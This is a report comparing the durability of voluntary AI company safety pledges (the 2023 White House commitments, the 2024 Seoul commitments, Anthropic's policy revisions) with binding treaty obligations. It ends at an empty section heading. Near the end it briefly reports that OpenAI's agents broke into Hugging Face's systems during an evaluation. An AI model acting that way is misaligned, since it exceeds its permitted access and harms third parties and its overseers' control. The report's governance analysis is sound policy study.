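# How long voluntary AI company commitments last, compared with binding treaty obligations

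## What pledges and treaties bind, and what durability means

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and guard them against theft. A few have also promised to stop training a model if its safeguards were not ready. States have been making promises to one another about weapons and pollution for much longer, in both binding treaties and non-binding declarations. Company promises and treaty duties end in different ways. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, announced a rewritten version of its main safety policy on 24 February 2026, and it took effect the same day. A state leaving an arms treaty typically must give notice months in advance, as the United States had to when it left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019.

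### Whom each promise binds

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make or keep. The best-known early examples are the pledges that the White House obtained from fifteen AI companies in 2023, which *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines. Such a promise applies only to the company that made it. If the company breaks it, customers, staff and journalists can complain, but the promise alone gives nobody a legal right. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which graded several ways of governing AI, gave the laboratories' voluntary commitments a failing mark for accountability and noted that companies revise them unilaterally. This follows almost directly from the definition of a voluntary commitment, so it is not evidence of how long the promises last. The lack of legal force can even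 help a pledge survive. President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the companies' pledges to the Biden White House stayed in place, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* points out.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards it will then apply. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, having worked on it with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Frameworks are voluntary commitments too, except where a law has since made them compulsory, but some of their statements are much firmer than others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains measures that the company expects to take whatever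 its rivals do, recommendations for the whole industry that it declines to follow alone, and safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". Whether a framework lasted therefore depends on which statement is being assessed. Much of the dispute concerns the pause commitment and the competitor clause. A pause commitment is a promise to stop training or releasing a model if the required safeguards are not ready. A competitor clause lets a company lower its safeguards, or makes them conditional, because of what rivals do.

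States also make political commitments, which are agreements that they intend to follow but that do not legally bind them. The declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, held between 2023 and 2026, are political commitments. The Seoul summit also produced a set of company pledges, which are separate from the governments' declaration. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews the international instruments on AI and finds only one that is legally binding, the Council of Europe's convention, which binds the states that ratify it.

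A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, whatever its title. A protocol or a pact may be a treaty, but an accord between a government and six companies is not, because companies are not states. For the same reason, a treaty does not bind companies directly. A parliament has to pass a statute, or a regulator has to issue a rule, which companies must then follow. In some countries, the constitution gives certain treaties domestic force without a further statute, but it is still national law that binds the companies. A treaty that limited the training of AI models would therefore depend on both the state's duty to other states and the domestic rule that applied the limit to companies, and either could fail while the other remained in force.

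### From signature to withdrawal

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on how treaty duties begin and end. It entered into force only in January 1980, more than ten years after negotiators adopted it. The United Nations counts 119 parties. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, though American governments have long treated many of its rules as binding custom.

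Signing most major treaties does not yet bind a state to them. Where a treaty requires ratification, signing authenticates the text and shows that the state is willing to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Until the state ratifies, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention requires it to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. That duty ends if the state makes clear it does not intend to become a party, which it can do without a notice period. A signed but unratified treaty is rather like a company's pledge in this respect.

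Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty it has signed. The parliamentary vote that people often call ratification is a domestic step that comes before this act. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) describes the steps for accession, which has the same legal effect but needs no earlier signature. A national body such as the parliament or the head of state approves the treaty, then the responsible authority signs an instrument and sends it to the UN Secretary-General. When it ratifies, a state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies some provision for itself, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's purpose. One party can therefore have narrower obligations than another from the start, which matters when judging whether its obligations have later shrunk.

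Even a ratified treaty may not be in force. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty enters into force as its text specifies or, if the text doesn't specify, once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, needs five ratifications. Once a treaty is in force, it binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda*.

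The state must then give the duty effect in domestic law, usually by passing an implementing law. Under Article 27, it cannot use its own legislation to justify failing to perform the treaty. If parliament never passes the implementing law, or later repeals it, the state is in breach of the treaty, but a company that the law would have covered has not breached any obligation.

A state needs the other parties' agreement to change a treaty. When a state proposes to amend a treaty among many parties, Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives every contracting state the right to take part in deciding how to respond and in negotiating any amendment. A party that does not accept the amendment remains bound by the old text. Anthropic, by contrast, can change its own policy with its board's approval. It must publish the new text, but can do so as late as the day the change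 takes effect.

Leaving a treaty is easier than amending it, but the Vienna Convention still restricts withdrawal. Article 54 allows a party to withdraw under the treaty's withdrawal clause, which sets the procedure and notice period, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If there is no such clause, Article 56 presumes that no party may withdraw unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. Even then, the departing state must give twelve months' notice. A state must normally leave the whole treaty, not just one article. It can revoke its notice at any time before the notice takes effect, so the waiting period gives the other parties a real chance to change its mind, which a company's same-day revision does not allow.

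Two other grounds for ending or suspending a treaty depend on events. The first, in Article 60, is material breach, which means repudiating the treaty in a way the Convention does not allow or violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty has two parties, the other party may terminate or suspend it. If it has more, the other parties may terminate or suspend it by unanimous agreement, and a state specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any party other than the offender may also suspend its own performance if the treaty is one where a material breach by one party radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are an example, since a state that keeps disarming while another rearms may be in danger.

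Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change has already occurred and the parties did not foresee it. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach, or use Article 62 to leave a treaty that fixes a boundary. A state that invokes Article 60 or 62 must also notify the other parties, give reasons and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months for objections.

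Anthropic defends its 2026 rewrite by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace. It adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument may be sensible, but a state that made it under Article 62 would fail the first condition, because the change has not happened. The state would have to find a withdrawal clause and serve out its notice period.

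No police force enforces treaties, and a determined government can stop complying. But a breach gives the other parties defined legal rights, and a state that withdraws leaves a dated record of its withdrawal.

### Four endings, and three things that can last

Pledges and treaties can end by repeal, revision, non-performance or expiry. Repeal means that a party drops the commitment, as when a state withdraws from a treaty or a company deletes a promise. The INF Treaty ended this way, although its duration was unlimited. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recounts that the United States left in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance, and that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the treaty either. If the American charge was right, the treaty had already failed through non-performance before the United States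 withdrew, and its lifespan depends on which event is counted as its end.

Revision means replacing the old text with a new one. The 1994 agreement that created the World Trade Organization replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 but kept most of its rules. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026.

Non-performance is harder to see, because the text of the commitment does not change. Sometimes the company itself reports it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed. The delay was minor, but the new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which the company justified as a way to avoid rushed testing. Anyone who compared the company's conduct only with the current text would no longer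 find the failure.

A commitment expires when its fixed term ends or when the party has done what it promised. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outside participants in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on 6 October, ahead of the January 2027 target, and took it off the list thirteen days later. Removing a completed commitment like this is not a sign of decay, although Anthropic made the comparison itself, so outsiders have to take the success partly on trust.

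How often commitments end by revision, withdrawal or quiet non-compliance will differ between pledges and treaties, for reasons that have little to do with good faith. A company that wants to do less can edit its own pledge, but a state needs the agreement of others to amend a treaty and, without it, must leave the treaty or quietly fall short. Counting only revisions would therefore make companies look less reliable than states, while counting only formal withdrawals would understate how often companies retreat from their commitments.

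Durability is how long a commitment keeps its text, its members and its effect on conduct. Changes to the text are the easiest to track, but a text may stay unchanged only because everyone has forgotten it. Members are easy to count, but parties tend to join agreements they already meant to keep. This selection effect can make an agreement look powerful when it has changed nobody's behaviour. The effect on conduct matters most, but measuring it requires guessing what the party would have done without the promise.

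A company can also do more than its written commitments require. The February 2026 rewrite removed Anthropic's promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Later that year, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as proactive, not a response to any incident. One delay is thin evidence, but it is enough to show that a company can drop a promise without abandoning the promised behaviour.

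### When a revision is a weakening

Companies revise frameworks for good reasons as well as bad ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a company may have learned that its original commitment was badly calibrated, or may have simplified the public document while tightening its internal practice. Without a published explanation, outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or backing away from them.

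A test based on wording is therefore more useful than one based on motives. A revision is a weakening if the new text requires less of the committed party or makes a firm duty conditional or optional, regardless of whether the change was wise or the company announced it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in AI companies' frameworks, likewise records disclosure of a change separately from its direction. In one of its examples, a safety case that "will be updated through red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards) became one that "may be updated if deemed necessary". The new text still covers updates but no longer requires them. Renumbering capability levels without changing their force or scope does not count as a material change.

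The test works clause by clause, because a single new version often points both ways. Anthropic's own revisions show the range:

- Version 2.2, of May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to withstand, where the earlier text had excluded only a narrower group. The company called this minor and argued that the risks in question did not warrant the protection. It asks less, so it is a weakening.
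- Version 3.1, of April 2026, spelled out that the company remains free to pause even where its policy does not require it to. That is a clarification.
- Version 3.2, later the same month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body within the company's governance, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers. It asks more.
- Version 3.4, of July 2026, required the company to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, where it had previously owed them to all staff with regular clearance. The same version obliged it to disclose when it had redacted the public edition. The first change is a weakening and the second a strengthening, and no obvious exchange rate exists between them.

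For some changes, the wording alone is not enough to apply the test. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic replaced lists of specific safeguards with a description of the outcome the safeguards must achieve. An outcome standard can be stricter than a checklist if someone demanding applies it, but looser if the company applies it to itself under deadline. Such a change is best recorded as "unclear".

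## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised the Biden administration that they would test, protect and report on their most powerful AI models. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined them on 12 September. The White House announced Apple as the sixteenth signatory on 26 July 2024 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). The Associated Press noted on 21 July 2023, in PBS News' *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that some of the promises called for outside oversight without naming an auditor or anyone who would hold the companies to account.

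### The eight promises and their limits

OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reproduces the July text in full. Each company commits to:

1. red-team its models, using both its own staff and outside experts, for risks that include weapons, hacking, bias and a model's ability to copy itself;
2. work towards sharing information with other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
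3. protect unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work, which a thief could copy) against hackers and disloyal staff;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws, for example through a bug bounty, a standing offer of payment for reported faults;
5. develop watermarks or similar tools that let users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on the abilities, limits and suitable uses of each significant new model;
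7. give priority to research on risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the commitments are much easier to check than others. Under the third, a company must restrict model weights to people whose jobs require access and must run a programme to detect insider threats. Under the seventh, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it's hard to imagine what would clearly break that promise. No provision sets a penalty, though a company that fell short might face a claim that it had deceived its customers.

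None of the eight commitments requires a company to pause. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that they do not explain how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could find an alarming ability, report it and still release the model without breaking its commitments.

The July text also covered few models. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" moves with the market, a company that always trails the leader could keep releasing models that those commitments didn't cover.

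The version for the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model. This broadened the scope and made the promises meaningful for companies behind the frontier. But the new version also weakened some of the duties. It applied the list of red-teaming risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and it qualified the passages on testing and information sharing with a reference to "contractual obligations", which gives a company some control over what it owes because it chooses its own contracts. These changes came less than eight weeks after the first seven companies signed, and the September text does not specify whether those companies moved to the new wording. Under either version, a company's cheaper models fall outside the scope if they are weaker than its best one, however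 many people use them.

Both texts have the same duration clause. The companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". There is no end date, notice period or procedure for leaving. The radio station WYSU (2023) reported that people saw the pledges as a "bridge" to government action, which is consistent with the clause. But the clause does not specify whose regulations count. A company could argue that the European Union's AI Act has already released it, and a critic could reply that promises to the White House last until there is an American law. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI evidently did not end the commitments, since his administration was still recruiting Apple nine months later.

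### How the companies scored

The most thorough check on the commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani published in October 2025. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording. Under weight security, for example, they asked separately about cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. Two of them independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attribute much of the initial disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

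A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had met the indicator. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count, nor did information gathered after 31 December 2024. Indicators that concerned a particular model were applied to the company's flagship model as of that date.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest, with four. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the first seven companies had signed seventeen months before it.

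| Signed | Scores in the published conference version |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon 66.7%, Meta 66.7%, Inflection 36.7% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3%, Nvidia 50.0%, Salesforce 50.0%, Cohere 43.4%, Adobe 36.7%, Palantir 36.7%, Scale AI 36.7%, Stability AI 36.7% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3% |

The average company publicly documented only about half of what it had promised, though the exact figure differs between versions of the paper. The abstract on the conference's web page gives 52%, and the longer online version gives 53%. The published conference version, which is the one to use, gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results. The 53.3% figure is better because it is more precise, but the individual scores in the table average only 52.5%, probably because Adobe's score is a misprint. Adobe appears before Cohere, which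 has a higher score, in a list that is otherwise in descending order. If Adobe's score were 50%, the overall average and the average for the September group would both match the published figures.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the other five were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The highest scorers, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, met two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic disclosed an insider-risk programme. The paper's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but that can't be right, because the average would be below 21% even if all five scoring companies had met two indicators. Some of the zeros are less worrying than others, because several signatories largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect.

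High scores also need careful interpretation. The companies averaged 92.2% on watermarking, but only eight of them made models that produce sound or images, and many of the others passed because they had nothing to watermark. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

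On information sharing, all sixteen companies earned a point for joining a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that worked on testing AI models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. Every company published its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway.

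The first seven signatories scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for the September group. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, its high scores partly reflect a selection effect.

### What the scores leave open

A zero in the study may mean that a company never carried out its promise, or that it did so without disclosing it. The study acknowledges this, and notes that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish evidence. Secrecy is especially plausible for model weights, because details of the defences could help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three weight-security indicators, so the companies that disclosed nothing could probably disclose more.

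The study also doesn't show whether, or how fast, compliance declined, because it scored each company only once and had no baseline from July 2023. A company that scored 50% may have risen from 20% or fallen from 80%. The evidence behind every score is public, so someone could apply the same indicators again to begin to establish a trend.

Earlier checks can't serve as the missing baseline because they used different standards. A year after the first signing, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work, objected in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that OpenAI's bug bounty excluded problems with its models. Five months later, at the study's cut-off, OpenAI met both indicators on bounties. OpenAI may have extended its programme in the meantime, or the scorers may have been more lenient than Stein-Perlman.

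At the same anniversary, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven companies what they had done to meet their commitments. All but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on information sharing and public reporting.

Stein-Perlman's broader complaint was that most companies technically met most of the commitments, but often weakly. He argued that a bounty that excludes many model faults still arguably satisfies the text. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the first commitment names that risk. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which may be a precursor to self-copying. Companies can hardly break a pledge worded this loosely, so even if it lasts for years, that is weak evidence that it affects their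 conduct.

### After the change of administration

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. He used Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists 78 revoked actions but does not include the company commitments.

Trump revoked Biden's order through an order of 20 January, as he confirmed in a White House letter to the Speaker of the House that March. People often credit the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which he signed on 23 January, but that order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), already describes Biden's order as revoked. It instructs officials to review what agencies did under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicts with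 the new policy.

Another Biden order, Executive Order 14141 of 14 January 2025, dealt with AI infrastructure. Wang and colleagues cite it among the policies on protecting model weights. Trump revoked it in July 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*.

Biden's main order lasted less than fifteen months because a new president could cancel it with a signature. Wang and colleagues note that the pledges stayed in place. The new president had no equivalent power over them because they were the companies' own promises.

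The government's side of the arrangement changed. In July 2023 the Biden administration said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it left office in January 2025. The review under Executive Order 14179 also covered work that companies could have used to meet their promises, such as the AI Safety Institute's guidelines on testing models for misuse. Since companies earned several of their information-sharing points through the institute, a change in government policy could lower a company's score even if the company did nothing differently.

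Within weeks Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its online transparency hub. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the deletion, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the company appeared to have given no notice. The deleted pledges included sharing information on AI risks and researching bias. Anthropic left up a separate set of Biden-era pledges on AI-generated sexual images. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

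Clark's statement makes it hard to call the deletion a repeal. The company took down its own copy of the promise but affirmed the promise, and the original wording remains in the archive of the Biden White House website. Still, it is harder for customers and staff to hold a company to a commitment it no longer displays.

Companies have meanwhile reported on newer pledges. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025) covers promises from the AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul. OpenAI wrote it for the Paris summit, so its focus on summit pledges doesn't imply that the company had abandoned its promises to the White House. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* likewise links some of the company's current practices to the Seoul commitments and a G7 code of conduct.

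Clark gave his assurance in March 2025, so it doesn't show whether companies or officials still invoke the 2023 commitments in late 2026. The Trump White House obtained a separate voluntary accord from six companies in September 2026, but that accord does not by itself cancel the 2023 commitments. If comparable regulation arrives, the 2023 commitments will lapse under their own terms, and neither the companies nor the government will have any duty to announce that they have lapsed.

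## The 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On 21 May 2024, as an AI summit opened in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Nine of these had already signed the White House commitments. The Seoul text went further by setting a deadline and by tying the decision to build or release a model to what the company learned about its risks.

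### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which committed each company to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France, just under nine months later. In the framework, each company had to set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable without adequate safeguards, explain how it would keep risks below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep its risks below the thresholds.

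Sixteen companies made the Seoul pause commitment at the same time, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them. A company that sets its thresholds high enough will never have to stop. A note at the end of the text offers some protection against this by saying that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

The UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that 27 nations had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that companies were still using their own thresholds in December 2025. To judge how much a model helps with biological weapons, OpenAI used the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, while Google DeepMind used a world without generative AI.

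The Seoul text also lets companies change their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes publicly. A company may therefore weaken its approach if it does so openly. It is less clear whether a company could use this clause to drop the promise to halt. The clause covers the approaches detailed in all eight numbered paragraphs, and the promise to halt is in the fourth, so a company could argue that it may. A critic could reply that the clause lets companies change how they keep the promise, but not drop it. This matters in practice because outside reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier pause commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

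The rest of the text restates the eight White House commitments in shortened form as "current best practices", and it applies only to models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Unlike the White House text, it has no clause that ends the commitments once regulation takes effect.

### Who published a framework

The Seoul commitments did not assign anyone to check the frameworks, so two non-profits did. METR keeps an index of any published policy for evaluating and managing severe AI risks, and warns that listing is not an endorsement. The Midas Project assigned letter grades, which involve more judgement.

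There were twenty signatories by the time of METR's count. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added further organisations to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. A comparison of the lists suggests that the four newcomers were 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia. An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published soon after the deadline, lists eleven frameworks, and the December 2025 edition lists twelve.

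| Status on METR's index | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework listed soon after the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) |
| Framework listed by December 2025 | Nvidia |
| No framework for severe risks in December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Of the eight companies in the last row, IBM had published a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as a framework for severe risks.

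The Midas Project (2025) published its results on 19 February 2025. It used 10 February as the deadline and assessed only the original sixteen companies. It found that ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. Six of the original sixteen have no framework in METR's index, so the other four of the ten had probably published documents that The Midas Project found incomplete. Meta and xAI, which The Midas Project names among the ten, both appear in METR's index.

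METR's figure of twelve out of twenty is the latest full count. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks, but all five were already among METR's twelve. The institute links the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union, so the Seoul commitments may have done little to prompt them.

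The Seoul commitments probably prompted some of the earlier frameworks. METR's first comparison of company policies, in August 2024, covered three policies, and half a year later there were eleven. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted their frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul commitments, and some of the other companies might have followed without a deadline. Still, the fact that so many published within a few months suggests that the deadline had an effect.

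### What the frameworks contain

The companies had promised both to publish a framework by the deadline and to include certain elements in it. METR's December 2025 comparison shows which of the twelve frameworks contained the main elements.

| Promised element | Frameworks that have it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
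| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, but only six of those frameworks had all three elements central to the promise. The six were from Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework had none of the elements.

Even six may be too high, because METR recorded whether an element was present, not how firmly the company had committed to it. For example, METR credited xAI with thresholds, although xAI's framework described them as thresholds the company "may utilize". The comparison also predates Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026, so it can't be relied on to describe the current frameworks.

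*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* looked more closely at quality. Lily Stelling and her colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

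These scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul text, which didn't require AI companies to match the nuclear industry, but some of the detailed findings are relevant to it. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Under the Seoul text, outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they can hardly do so when the threshold is this vague. Most of the frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, although the same companies had promised in Seoul to halt, without that qualification.

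### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

The companies had also promised to be open about individual models, but the text set no deadline for this. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports what a model can do and how it tested the model's safety. On 2 April Google DeepMind said the documents were "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) found in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had still not published any a week later. The company also didn't answer their question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model.

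According to TIME, a Google executive said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow at the full launch, but Google had already opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published the first model card 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it replaced that card with a 17-page version that described specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

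On 29 August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025). Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that its models went through rigorous checks, including some by the UK AI Security Institute. But it told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's public release.

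Whether Google broke its promise depends on the clause. The Seoul text requires a company to assess risks before it deploys a model, and Google maintains that it did. Companies should consider the results of outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so late access for the institute is not a clear violation. They must report publicly on their models, but the text doesn't specify when, so a report five weeks late still counts. Google's position is weakest on the eighth paragraph, under which a company must explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing its models. Google did so only after about five months, when the letter was about to be published.

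The letter's signatories seem to have recognised where the commitments were loosely worded. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they want Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set timeline, and name the outside testers. If the original text had included these terms, there would have been much less to dispute.

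Other companies had similar gaps. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool 22 days before publishing the tool's safety report. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report for it by late August. OpenAI also declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The Seoul definition of frontier AI gives that argument some support, regardless of how many people use the model. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London.

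### How governments followed up

In the summer of 2025, parliamentarians asked the British government, which had announced the commitments, whether Google was keeping them. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records the minister Feryal Clark's reply of 7 July. She said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, that the AI Security Institute was in discussions with the major developers, and that the government welcomed Google's recent publication. She had given almost the same answer five days earlier when asked whether ministers would raise the matter with Google.

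By January 2026 Google had given the institute access to a later model, Gemini 3, before release. A parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same, and the government replied that it does not give "a running commentary" on the models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). There may be good security reasons for this, but it means the public can't use the government to check companies' claims about outside testing. No government appears to have publicly recorded any company breaching the Seoul commitments.

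The later summits did not review the frameworks either. The Seoul text did not require the Paris summit to do so, and the politics had changed by the time it opened. US Vice President JD Vance argued there for putting "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, and both the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit's declaration.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, companies made a new set of promises, the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, describes two: to publish anonymised data on how people use AI, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that made them. All seven had also signed the Seoul commitments. Perrigo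 (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, noted that the new commitments made no overt mention of the earlier summits' work on AI risks. They didn't cancel the Seoul promises, but the summits' focus had changed, which Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes as a shift from AI safety towards adoption and development.

Later in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, a UK parliamentary committee wrote to the government to ask whether it still considered voluntary commitments sufficient.

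The deadline let outsiders check whether companies had complied, and most of the signatories produced a document. The text set no penalty for those that didn't, and they don't seem to have lost their place at the summits. For example, Mistral still had no framework on METR's list in December 2025, but its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a keynote speech at the New Delhi summit two months later.

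## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

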